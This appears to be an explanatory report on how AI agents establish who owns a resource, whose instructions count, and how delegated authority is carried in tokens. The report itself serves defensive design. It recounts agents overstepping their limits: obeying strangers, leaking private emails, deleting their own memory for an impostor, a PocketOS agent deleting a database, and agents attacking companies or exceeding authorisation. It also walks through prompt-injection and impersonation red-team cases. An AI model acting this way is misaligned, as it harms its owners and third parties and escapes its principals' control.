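*Reserved namespaces* are better evidence of a link to an organisation. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript, publishers need permission from the account that holds a prefix such as @example to use it. Maven Central, a registry for Java, ties many prefixes to domain names and requires publishers to prove they control the domain with a DNS record. A package's prefix therefore shows that its publisher had the right to use it. But @example may belong to whoever claimed it first rather than to an organisation called Example, and a Maven prefix is only as reliable as the domain check behind it.

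### Web services

An agent that calls another company's web service may find two files there that help identify the service's owner. RFC 9728, a 2025 internet standards document, describes one of them, called *protected-resource metadata*. In it, a service lists details such as the servers that issue tokens for it and the kinds of access it supports. The file can also include a display name and links to the service's terms.

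The metadata shows an agent where to request permission, which is often more useful than the owner's name. It has no field that proves who the legal owner is, and the publisher can choose any display name. The standard requires the agent's software to check that the address in the file exactly matches the one it set out to use, and to discard the file if it doesn't. This stops one service from posing as another, but it doesn't detect when the agent chose the wrong service to begin with. Several services on one host can each have their own metadata, so an agent shouldn't apply one file to the whole host.

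The other file is *security.txt*, which RFC 9116 (2022) defines. It contains an address for reporting security problems and a mandatory expiry date, after which readers should not rely on the file. It covers only the exact domain or network address where the agent found it, not its subdomains.

A website's security.txt file can help an agent that has accidentally entered a system find someone to notify. It does not prove ownership, because anyone who can write to the website can replace the file, and the listed contact may be an outside security firm. RFC 9116 warns researchers not to assume that the presence or absence of the file grants or denies permission to test the site.

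### How the evidence compares

Knowing who could write each of these records helps an agent judge how reliable it is. A tag or a display name is only as reliable as the person who typed it, while the provider assigns an account number and an outside authority issues a certificate after making its own checks.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it does not prove | How it misleads or goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
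| Registration record (RDAP) | Who holds the name or address block on paper | Who runs the system or owns its data | Redaction, proxies, missing resellers, reassigned addresses |
| DNS record or web file | Control of the domain at the time of the check | The controller's identity | Shared servers, hosting providers, redirects, abandoned DNS records |
| Organisation name in a certificate | That a verified organisation obtained it for this domain | Who runs the server or owns its data | Similar names, sale of the domain before expiry |
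| Cloud account identifier | Which account controls the resource | Which company is behind the account | Incomplete lists, contractors' accounts, acquisitions |
| Ownership tag | That someone with tagging rights wrote it | That it is true | Staff changes, copied settings |
| Repository owner | Which account controls the repository | Who has rights in the code | Forks, reused account names |
| Package maintainers | Who can publish new versions | Any link to a company | Departed maintainers, hijacked accounts |
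| Reserved namespace | That the publisher had rights in the namespace | That the holder is the company it resembles | Names claimed by strangers, expired domains |
| Protected-resource metadata | Where the service sends clients for tokens | Legal ownership | Self-chosen names, one file applied to a whole host |
| security.txt | Where to report a security problem | Ownership or permission to test | Expired files, outside contacts |

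### Weighing the evidence on the shared bucket

Evidence from different sources can conflict. Suppose the buyer's agent is checking whether its company owns the shared bucket. The bucket's name includes the buyer's name, but its account identifier isn't on the buyer's list of accounts.

The agent can weigh each fact using Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It estimates how likely the fact would be if the buyer owned the bucket, and how likely if the supplier did. It then divides the first estimate by the second and multiplies the odds that the buyer is the owner by the result. The numbers here are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that one of the two companies owns the bucket.

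| Evidence | Probability if the buyer owns it | Probability if the supplier owns it | Odds that the buyer owns it | Chance that the buyer owns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The bucket carries the buyer's name | 0.95 | 0.4 | 2.375 to 1 | about 70% |
| The account is not on the buyer's list | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.053 to 1 | about 5% |

The bucket's name is weak evidence, because a supplier could easily name a bucket after the customer it serves. The name is 0.95 ÷ 0.4 = 2.375 times as likely if the buyer owns the bucket as if it doesn't. The account identifier is much stronger evidence. If the buyer's list of accounts is nearly complete, one of its own accounts would be missing only 2% of the time, compared with 90% for someone else's account. The odds that the buyer is the owner therefore fall to 2.375 × (0.02 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.053 to 1.

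That result depends heavily on how complete the list is. If the buyer's list omitted 30% of its accounts instead of 2%, the same evidence would leave a 44% chance that the buyer owned the bucket. Before relying on the result, the agent would do better to ask who maintains the list than to collect more clues from the bucket.

The calculation also goes wrong if the agent counts one fact twice. Suppose the bucket has a tag with the buyer's name on it, and the agent gives the tag the same weight as the bucket's name. Before it looks at the account identifier, its estimate will rise from 70% to 85%. But if the same person named the bucket and wrote the tag, the tag adds almost no evidence and the estimate should stay near 70%. An attacker who wants the agent to believe that the buyer owns the bucket will always use the buyer's name, and could add any number of such labels, so they don't help the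 agent distinguish real ownership from deliberate deception.

At 5%, the agent should treat the bucket as the supplier's and find out whether the supplier agrees to the deletion. Even a high figure would not have meant the agent had permission to delete everything, because the supplier might still have rights in the price lists it uploaded.

### Binding the check to the action

An agent can identify the right owner and still act on the wrong resource. Suppose it checks at 10:00 that a bucket belongs to the buyer and sends a delete command at 10:05. S3 finds buckets by name, so if somebody deleted the bucket in those five minutes and another account created one with the same name, the command would go to the new bucket. The agent could also simply check one bucket and then take a different name from an old settings file. In either case, if the agent's credential works on the other bucket,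 the command will succeed regardless of the earlier check.

The fix is to make the check part of the command. In September 2020, AWS's *Amazon S3 bucket owner condition helps to validate correct bucket ownership* (2020) announced a feature that does this. The agent adds the account number of the owner it expects:

```
aws s3api delete-object --bucket shared-prices \
  --key march.csv --expected-bucket-owner 111122223333
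```

S3 compares that number with the actual owner's when the request arrives, so the agent no longer relies on what was true at 10:00. If the numbers differ, the request fails and the file stays where it is. Copying a file involves two buckets, so the agent can specify an expected owner for each.

AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition* illustrates the benefit with a customer, Bea, whose application writes to a bucket in her test account. She puts the application into service without changing the bucket's name in its settings. Because the application has access to the test bucket, it writes real customers' data there without any error. If Bea had included her production account's number with each request, the writes would have failed. Both accounts are hers, so the condition distinguishes between accounts, not between companies.

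The expected account number must come from a source other than the bucket. If an agent looks up the bucket's owner and copies the result into its command, the check catches only a change of owner between the lookup and the command. In the shared-bucket case, the number should come from the buyer's list or the supply contract. The agent can also use a harmless read request to test whether a bucket belongs to any account on the list. If the read works without the condition but fails with each of the buyer's numbers in turn, the bucket belongs to an account not on the list.

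The condition has some gaps:

- It checks who owns the bucket, so it can't detect that a particular file belongs to the supplier under the "object writer" setting.
- It does not check the bucket's settings or whether its contents have changed.
- A few operations, including creating and listing buckets, don't support it. S3 ignores the number in those requests instead of rejecting them, so an agent could believe it had protection that it lacked.

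It also doesn't check authority. PocketOS owned the database that its coding agent deleted, so such a condition would have allowed the command.

Other resources have partial equivalents. Web services can support a condition that rejects a change if a file differs from the version the agent last read, which would stop the agent from overwriting a price list that the supplier updated a minute earlier. Software installers can require a package to match a hash recorded in advance. Both conditions check a resource's content without identifying its owner. Many services don't let a request name an expected owner, so the agent's operator has to build that check into the software that carries out the agent's commands, as close to the action as possible.

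S3 returns "Access Denied" when the bucket's owner doesn't match the expected one, which is the same message an agent gets when it lacks an ordinary permission. An agent trying to finish its task may retry without the expected-owner condition, and this time the deletion may work. The software around the agent should add the expected owner to every request, so that the agent cannot leave it out.

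## Whose instructions should an agent follow, and how well do agents tell?

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. The procurement manager's request, an email from the supplier and the contents of a price list all arrive in one long sequence, and any of them could contain an order to delete something. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules about which of these orders their models should follow, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. Both documents rank the company that makes the model first, then the business that deploys it, then the user, and they give no authority to a stranger's email.

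### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) gives every instruction a level, and higher levels override lower ones. In the Spec, a "developer" is a customer that builds an application on OpenAI's models. In the shared-bucket example, that would be the buyer or the software firm that built the buyer's agent.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
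|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec, its policies or a system message | Root |
| Developer | The business that builds the application, or a default in the Spec | Root and system |
| User | The person using the application, or a default in the Spec | Any level above |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Any level above, even by implication |
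| No authority | Quoted text, files, images, tool outputs and the model's own earlier messages | Does not apply |

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that having many levels lets a small set of fixed rules keep the model safe while users and businesses remain free to change a larger set of defaults. For example, the model should generally mock a user who asks it to, because the policy against abuse has a low level, but it should refuse a request for help with a bomb.

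To work out which instructions apply, the model should collect all the candidates and give each one the level of the rule or message that contains it. It should then discard any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, is replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. Lower-level text must not influence how the model interprets a higher-level rule, even if the text contains a moral appeal or a clever argument.

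An agent can use text as information even if the text has no authority to instruct it. If a web page contains an instruction for visiting language models to add a link to their answers, a model can use what the page says about its subject but should leave the link out.

Someone with authority can tell an agent to follow some of the instructions in such text. In one of the Spec's examples, a shop gives its customer service agent a customer's preferences in quotation marks, and tells it to follow those about style but ignore any that affect substance. The customer wants every reply to end with a certain phrase and wants any shipping discount they ask for. The agent should use the phrase but refuse a request for free shipping.

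People also lend authority without mentioning it. A programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to respect the instruction files in the project, although the agent reads them through a tool. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record this as a clarification made in October 2025. The Spec's advice on instructions that arrive through a tool depends on the case:

- If they clearly have nothing to do with the task, the model should ignore them.
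- If the user clearly intended them and the risk is low, it should follow them.
- If the user may have intended them but they could cause serious side effects, it should ask.
- Otherwise, it should proceed on its best guess and state the assumption prominently.

The model should also consider where the text came from. An instruction file in the project's folder deserves more trust than a text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

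A request from the right person also has limits. The model and the user should share an understanding of which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The model and any sub-agents it uses must stay within that scope, even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. The model should also act as if its actions have real effects unless explicitly told otherwise, even if it is probably in a test. The Spec already contained this last rule when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so writing it down was not enough to prevent the attack.

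### What changed in October 2026

The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, groups the rules under five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI wants a balance between a model that applies instructions word for word, which fails in situations nobody foresaw, and one that secretly decides what the user really wants, which is paternalistic.

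The new edition includes an example of a limit on what a user can authorise. A user tells the model to get a $150 flight change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must tell the user that it failed and ask whether they will pay the fee.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated the order of authority in its Model Spec and gave clearer guidance on authorisation. OpenAI also made controlling side effects a user-level principle. The 2025 edition had placed it at root level, where nobody could override it, while users and developers could explicitly override user-level principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

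If "user level" still has its earlier meaning, the change matters most for resources that the user doesn't own. A user who tells an agent to tidy a folder without worrying about mistakes accepts a risk to their own files. If some of the files belong to the supplier, the user also accepts that risk on the supplier's behalf, and being a user doesn't give them the right to do that.

### Anthropic's principals

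Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has a similar order under different names. Claude's principals are Anthropic, *operators* (the businesses that deploy Claude) and users. Claude generally trusts them in that order, although an operator cannot remove certain protections for users. A party's standing depends on its role in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who writes an operator's instructions is treated as an operator, and another AI agent can be a user.

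Everyone else is a non-principal, including the other side in a negotiation. Claude should treat documents, search results and tool outputs the same way. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information and decide what to do based on what its principals want. Claude should still be honest and considerate towards non-principals, without representing their interests.

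The constitution covers chains of agents in more detail than the 2025 Spec. When Claude directs sub-agents, it acts as their operator or user, and whatever they send back is information. If an agent without the authority to approve an action relays an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved. Under the constitution, users can also have authority over different things. For example, one may be in charge of a project's design while another controls its budget.

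### An email about a delivery address

Suppose the supplier's agent emails the buyer's agent to say that the buyer's usual warehouse is full, that next week's parts should go to a different address, and that the buyer's logistics team has already agreed.

Under both sets of rules, the email has no authority as an instruction to the buyer's agent. The agent can read it, compare it with the purchase order and ask the logistics team whether it agreed to the change. The statement that the team agreed is only a report of an approval, and it comes from the party that wants the change.

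The answer is less obvious if the procurement manager told the agent that morning to deal with the supplier's emails. That instruction gives the emails some authority, and the agent could reasonably confirm a delivery time without asking anyone. But changing the delivery address could send the parts to a stranger's warehouse, and correcting the order afterwards wouldn't bring them back. The manager may have meant to include address changes, but the agent should ask because the possible harm is serious.

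The 2026 Spec has an example close to this one. According to Clubic, a model that may pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking must still stop when the supplier's bank details are at issue. This seems like the right answer to an easy case, because fraudsters often try to redirect payments. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't show a model what to do in a hard case.

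It doesn't take much to make the email a hard case:

- **The supplier may have a right to choose.** Suppose the contract lets the supplier pick between two of the buyer's warehouses, and the email picks one. The supplier is still a non-principal, but it is now entitled to decide. The buyer presumably wants to honour its contract, so the agent should probably make the change. It would learn this from the contract, because the order of authority ranks the people who instruct the agent and says nothing about who has rights against them.
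- **Two managers may disagree.** The logistics manager tells the agent to accept the new address, and the procurement manager tells it to refuse. Both are users. Under the 2025 Spec, a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level, so on a literal reading whoever typed last would win. Anthropic's constitution allows for users with different areas of authority, but somebody has to tell Claude which manager is in charge of addresses.
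- **The software may mislabel the email.** The application sets the role of each message. If the buyer's software pastes incoming email into the user's message, the supplier's request arrives at the same level as the manager's. OpenAI advises businesses to mark such text as untrusted, and asks the model to infer where pasted text begins and ends if they haven't. It admits that without such marking, telling malicious text from a developer's instructions can be extremely difficult.

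The rules also don't establish whether the supplier's agent sent the email, or whether the supplier allowed it to make this request. Establishing either takes evidence from outside the conversation, such as cryptographic proof of delegation.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reports what happened when people tried to mislead agents about whom to obey. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents in a live but isolated set-up, and many of them tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. Each agent had an email account, access to the group chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine. It could run shell commands on that machine and edit its own operating instructions.

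Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. Shapira and colleagues call each agent's principal its "owner", meaning the person who set it up and controlled its permissions.

The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one clear example is enough to show that one exists. They did not estimate how often the agents failed. They did not give every agent the same requests, so the cases can't show whether Claude or Kimi was safer. OpenClaw was at an early stage and had many faults, including scheduled tasks that often failed to run.

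### Requests from strangers

Shapira and colleagues found that the agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. Two of them, Doug and Mira, ran commands, listed files, transferred data and revealed the contents of documents for a researcher who was not their owner. They did refuse to hand over their configuration files. Some of the requests they carried out had no clear purpose and didn't benefit the owner, who was paying for the computing.

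Ash made the largest disclosure. A researcher complained about lost emails, rejected each solution Ash suggested and accused it of violating privacy. Ash apologised. The researcher then said that time was running out and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day. Ash provided 124 records, each with a sender's address, a subject line and an internal message number. Most had nothing to do with the researcher. When he then asked for the text of the emails, Ash sent the contents of nine that were unrelated to him.

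The researchers planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in a mailbox that Jarvis could access. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number in an email, but when the non-owner asked for the whole email, Jarvis provided it unredacted.

Jarvis's two answers suggest it was judging how dangerous a request looked. If it had checked whether this person had any right to the owner's mail, it would have refused both times. Doug made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. When a researcher asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner, it became suspicious and refused, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

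In another case, Ash asked the wrong person for confirmation. A non-owner told Ash a secret, a fictional password, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and eventually proposed resetting its whole email set-up. It checked that the non-owner wanted this and went ahead when she approved again. Ash lost access to its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the software. The email was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

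Ash was right to check before doing something drastic. But the email set-up was there to serve its owner, and the non-owner had no right to approve its removal. Ash's second check also went to the non-owner, so it could not authorise the removal either.

### A copied name and a disputed account

Discord users can change their display names, but each account has a permanent user ID. After Ash refused a series of requests from a non-owner, that person changed his display name to match that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the user ID didn't match and refused again.

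The impostor then opened a new private channel. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted him as Chris because of the name and the way he wrote. It followed his instructions to shut down the system and delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The impostor was also able to rename the agent and reassign administrative access.

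Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, so it can make the same comparison in any channel. They note that this works only on Discord. An agent that also takes instructions by email would need a reliable identifier there too, and some services may not offer one.

A permanent ID shows which account sent a message, but not whether someone else has taken over that account. In another case, an attacker posing as the agents' owner claimed that the owner's Discord account had been compromised. The agents correctly rejected this as manipulation, but they relied on the same Discord account to check the claim. If the claim had been true, the intruder would have answered the check, and the agents would have been taking the intruder's orders. A reliable check required a channel that the alleged intruder didn't control.

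### Rules that a stranger could rewrite

A non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on GitHub, where the non-owner could change it at any time without Ash noticing.

The non-owner added special days with their own rules to the constitution. On one, Ash was supposed to try to get other agents to shut down, and it did try after somebody reminded it to check what day it was. On another, it could send certain emails without permission. The non-owner also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it. Ash shared the link to the constitution with other agents that asked about it, and explained its purpose.

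Under OpenAI's rules, the document would have had no authority, since Ash read it through a tool and Ash's owner had not said to obey it. But the attack would be harder to dismiss if the owner had approved the document's first version. An agent that treats a document as binding gives authority to everyone who can edit it, including people who gain access later. The 2025 Spec covers a related case, in which a user tells the model to follow security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has changed them to require turning off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. Under the Spec, the model should ask the user before changing anything.

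### Refusals that held

Some attacks failed. The agents recognised a broadcast message with hidden instructions as a breach of policy. They refused to help forge an email's sender or to tamper with stored data by editing files directly. In another case, one agent warned its partner that a researcher's requests looked like social engineering, and the two worked out a safety policy together.

Ash also refused one demand while giving in to a series of others. It had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, then rejected every remedy as inadequate to get a larger one. Ash removed the researchers' names from its memory and agreed to leave the server, but it would not delete its entire memory file, even when another agent argued that it should. After Ash had spent over an hour promising to leave, Chris told it that the server was Ash's own,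 and Ash replied that it would stay.

Most of the requests that the agents refused looked suspicious in themselves. Forging an email is wrong whoever asks for it, so an agent can refuse without knowing who its principal is. But listing files or forwarding a message can breach confidence if the wrong person asks for it. These failures and refusals suggest that the agents were better at recognising bad requests than at recognising when someone had no right to make an ordinary request.

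### Do agents know whom they serve?

Shapira and colleagues argue that agents lack a model of whom they serve and whom their actions affect. They place the agents at the third of six levels of autonomy. An agent at this level can carry out a defined task by itself but cannot reliably recognise when it should defer to its owner.

This explanation fits Ash's email reset, its publication of other people's names, and how easily strangers got the agents to work for them. But other cases show that the agents knew something about their owners. Ash told one suspicious non-owner to take his requests to Chris, and abandoned its promise to leave as soon as Chris objected. Doug recognised that a stranger's meeting request was suspicious.

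The cases better support a narrower claim, that the agents had some idea of who their owners were but did not reliably use it, especially when a request looked harmless. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same problem with authorisation when it attacked a real company. If this is the problem, making an agent check what it knows about its owner before it acts will help more than giving it more information.

The other part of the argument is that language models read instructions and data in the same context, with no separate channel that only their principals can write to. A label can mark a passage as coming from the user or a tool, but the label is also part of that context, and whether the model treats the passage accordingly depends on its training.

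Training helps models decide whose instructions to follow. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rank its sources. They used generated examples to teach it to follow lower-ranked text that fitted the higher-ranked instructions, and to answer as if it had never seen lower-ranked text that conflicted with them. The model became much harder to manipulate, even by some kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests. Training GPT-5 mini on *IH-Challenge*, a dataset OpenAI released in 2026 for the same purpose, raised its average score across 16 tests from about 84% to 94%.

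So a shared context does not make the problem hopeless, but a model that fails 6% of such tests is still unsafe to rely on alone against an attacker who can keep trying. Ranking also needs correct labels. It could have helped Ash with the constitution, which came from a web page and should have had no authority. It would have helped less with the copied name, because messages from Chris and from strangers both reached Ash through Discord. If the software labels them all as user messages, even a model that ranks sources perfectly will obey the impostor.

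### Staying within the scope

OpenAI also tests how well its models follow its own rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests based on the Spec, which covers conflicting instructions as well as matters such as honesty and style. When OpenAI updated the Spec in October, the company acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully follow the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

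A month earlier, OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This differs from Ash's problem with impostors, because an agent can correctly identify its principal, ignore every stranger and still do more than the principal allowed. Better ranking of instruction sources would not necessarily prevent that.

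### Several legitimate users

Everyone who misled Ash was an outsider. In a company, an agent may also receive conflicting instructions from people who are all entitled to use it, and most assistants are poorly equipped for this. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built around one person but begin to involve others. Such assistants organise both information and authority around one primary user, a design they call the *single-user assumption*.

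The assumption that an agent has a single user is built into several parts of the technology. The standard conversation format usually has one "user" role for all human input, so instructions from two managers can look like one person changing their mind. Training teaches the model to produce a good reply to that user. Training feedback is often reduced to a single score, which doesn't represent several people with different aims and authority.

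People can affect an assistant, or be affected by it, without using it. It might reveal one person's stored data to somebody who shares the account, or draw sensitive conclusions about a person who never spoke to it. It can also mistake a third party's speech for its user's instructions. For example, if a visiting supplier says in an office meeting that the old price files can be deleted, a voice assistant could treat that as an instruction from its user.

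Chen and colleagues began with 3,470 distinct records from database searches and kept only studies that linked other people's involvement to an identifiable risk. Their collection can therefore show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often. They found that proposed solutions covered the risks unevenly. They also point to recent work by Yang and colleagues on agents with several principals, which directly addresses conflicting instructions, access control and coordination.

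The buyer in the shared-bucket example can fill part of this gap itself. It could state in the agent's developer-level instructions that the logistics manager decides on addresses and the procurement manager on orders, and list a permanent account ID for each. Under OpenAI's order of authority, no user could change that list by asking. The software would still have to show the agent which account each message came from, and the agent would have to check that account against the list.

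## How can an agent prove whose authority it carries?

The buyer's agent sends the storage service a command to delete a price list, along with a credential. The service has no access to the procurement manager's message, so to decide whether to carry out the command, it must determine which agent sent it, whom the agent is acting for, and what limits that person set.

Many credentials leave out at least one of these facts. *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says people now commonly give agents their own personal or work logins. The service then has no sign that anyone else is using the account. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which hidden instructions on a web page lead an employee's agent to export a customer list. The company's logs would show a legitimate employee running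 a legitimate export, with no field to record the agent or the web page that prompted it.

An *API key*, a fixed secret that a program sends with each request, reveals even less. NIST notes that the key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it, and that it gives broad access to the service. Keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, and the PocketOS agent found the token it used in an unrelated file.

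A service may also need information about an agent's limits to avoid misleading the person it serves. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal gives it access to everything a doctor could see, including a video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it suggests a diagnosis without using the video and adds a standard caveat that nobody notices. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have sent the video to a person for review.

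### How OAuth works

OAuth 2.0 is the usual way for a person to give one program limited access to their account on another service without sharing a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, also relies on it. South and colleagues use the example of an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. In the most common version of the process:

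1. The calendar sends the traveller's browser to the airline's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The traveller signs in there, so the calendar never receives the password. The server shows the traveller what the calendar has asked for.
3. The traveller agrees, and the server sends the browser back to the calendar with a short-lived code.
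4. The calendar exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The calendar includes the token in its requests. The airline checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then returns the itinerary.

OpenID Connect extends OAuth with an *ID token*, a signed statement about who the user is. The service that signs the user in and issues this token is the *OpenID provider*.

The traveller needs to be present only once, because the calendar uses the same information every day. OAuth's designers intended access to continue after the user goes offline. But an agent's needs are harder to list in advance. The buyer's agent might start with the price files and discover halfway through that it needs the supply contract, which is in another system. If the manager has gone home, the agent has to stop unless it already has a permission broad enough to cover unforeseen needs.

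Asking for consent at every step can cause consent fatigue. NIST warns that people who face constant requests click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending people login prompts until they approve one.

OAuth's basic flow is also designed for one client calling one service. If the buyer's agent hands its token to a second agent, the storage service still receives a token issued to the first. The second agent can use it because most access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever presents them, including a thief. An extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief would need the key as well. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

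### Three tokens for one request

South and colleagues propose an extension of OAuth and OpenID Connect for agents. The manager signs in to the buyer's OpenID provider and registers the agent there. The agent's requests then rely on three tokens:

- The **user ID token** identifies the manager. It is the same kind of token that people already use for everyday logins.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent, and can also describe its capabilities and limitations.
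- The **delegation token** refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do for the manager. The manager signs it.

Suppose the manager wants the agent to delete the price files from 2025, and the storage service accepts this scheme. The delegation token might look like this, with invented field names:

```
{
  "user_token_hash": "9f2c...",
  "agent_token_hash": "41ab...",
  "service": "https://storage.example",
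  "action": "delete",
  "resource": "shared-prices/2025/*",
  "purpose": "remove outdated price files",
  "expires": "2026-12-01T17:00:00Z",
  "revocation_check": "https://login.buyer.example/revoked"
}
```

The manager's digital signature covers all these fields. When a delete command arrives, the service makes four checks:

1. **The user.** It confirms that the ID token identifies the manager and that an OpenID provider it trusts signed the token.
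2. **The agent.** It verifies the agent-ID token. It should also make the sender prove that it holds the agent's private key, because otherwise anyone who copied the three tokens could use them.
3. **The link between them.** It checks the manager's signature and recomputes both hashes. Another of the buyer's agents can't borrow the delegation, because its own agent-ID token would produce a different hash.
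4. **The limits.** It checks that the token names this service, covers this action and file, and is still in force.

A request to delete `2025/march.csv` at noon on 1 December would pass. A request to delete `2026/march.csv` would fail, and so would any request after the token expires.

The manager had asked the agent to delete "outdated" files, but the token specifies a folder. South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous to enforce by itself. They prefer rules that list resources, because ordinary software can enforce them even after an attacker has fooled the agent. They suggest that a language model could translate a plain-language instruction into a precise rule for the user to review and approve. The manager still has to notice a bad translation, such as a rule that lets the agent delete a 2025 folder containing a price list still in force.

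The manager needs a key to sign the delegation token, and an ordinary login doesn't usually provide one. The buyer would have to issue the key and give the service a reliable way to match it to the manager. The key also has to be kept where the agent can't use it. NIST describes agents that run on an employee's computer with the employee's own account. If the manager's key is on that computer and works without a fingerprint or similar confirmation, the agent could sign its own delegation token, which would then pass all four checks.

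South and colleagues also consider *verifiable credentials*, signed statements that an agent can present directly to another party without always relying on one central provider. The agent can choose to disclose only the facts the other party needs. For example, it could show that it works for the buyer without revealing the manager's email address. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for tasks like renewing and revoking tokens, and companies would have to rebuild much of this for verifiable credentials. South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be most practical.

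The three-token scheme is a research proposal. A later white paper, with South as lead editor, still lists delegated authority among the complex long-term questions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab presents the paper as part of a joint project with Consumer Reports.

### Delegation and impersonation

RFC 8693, an internet standards document from January 2020, already offers a way to name both the user and the agent in one token. It defines *token exchange*, in which a program trades one token for another that suits its next request. The buyer's agent could send the manager's token and its own to an authorisation server and receive a new token for the storage service:

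```
{
  "sub": "procurement-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-4" },
  "aud": "https://storage.example",
  "scope": "delete"
}
```

The `sub` field (for "subject") names the person whose authority the agent is using, in this case the manager. The `act` field, or *actor claim*, names the agent. A token with both fields represents delegation, because the agent acts for the manager under its own name. If the server omits the actor claim, the service receives only the manager's name, and the agent is impersonating the manager. RFC 8693 allows both, so a company can adopt token exchange and still have agents that impersonate their users.

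With the actor claim, the storage service can record that an agent deleted the file on the manager's behalf. It can also apply different rules to each, such as letting the manager delete files directly but requiring a second approval for an agent. If the agent misbehaves, the buyer can block it without locking the manager out.

In this design, the storage service relies on the authorisation server to have checked that the manager agreed to the delegation, because it doesn't see a signature from the manager. This is easier to deploy than giving every employee a signing key, but a poorly run or compromised server could assert a delegation that nobody made.

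According to Darinor, an October 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, the body behind OpenID Connect, recommended that agents use delegated authority instead of impersonation. Darinor thinks most agent software has yet to make this change. That is one company's opinion, but it is consistent with what NIST reports about people sharing their logins.

### Newer proposals

Much of the later work tries to add detail to these tokens or make them usable between companies. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) would require a token to identify the agent's type, its model, the organisation that provides it and the running instance. The token would also identify whoever delegated authority to the agent, and should include the purpose.

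OIDC-A also recommends *attestation*, cryptographic evidence about the agent's origin and integrity. This could help a service detect tampering with the agent's software. It wouldn't show that the manager had asked for the deletion, because an agent running unmodified software can still exceed its instructions.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has received several proposals. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires within six months unless someone updates it, so a draft's existence is little evidence of whether companies will use it.

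*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) is a draft that lets an agent get consent in the middle of a task. When a service receives a request without the necessary permission, it can prompt the agent to get the user's explicit consent. The resulting token records the chain from the user through the client application to the agent. The agent doesn't have to ask for every permission in advance, but the user still has to be available and pay attention. The draft expired in February 2026.

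The *OAuth Actor Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that OAuth has no single, interoperable way to state that one party received an authorisation and another is now using it. The actor claim partly meets this need. A common format would help the buyer's and supplier's systems read each other's tokens correctly, but the profile leaves each deployment to decide whether a given agent may act for a given person.

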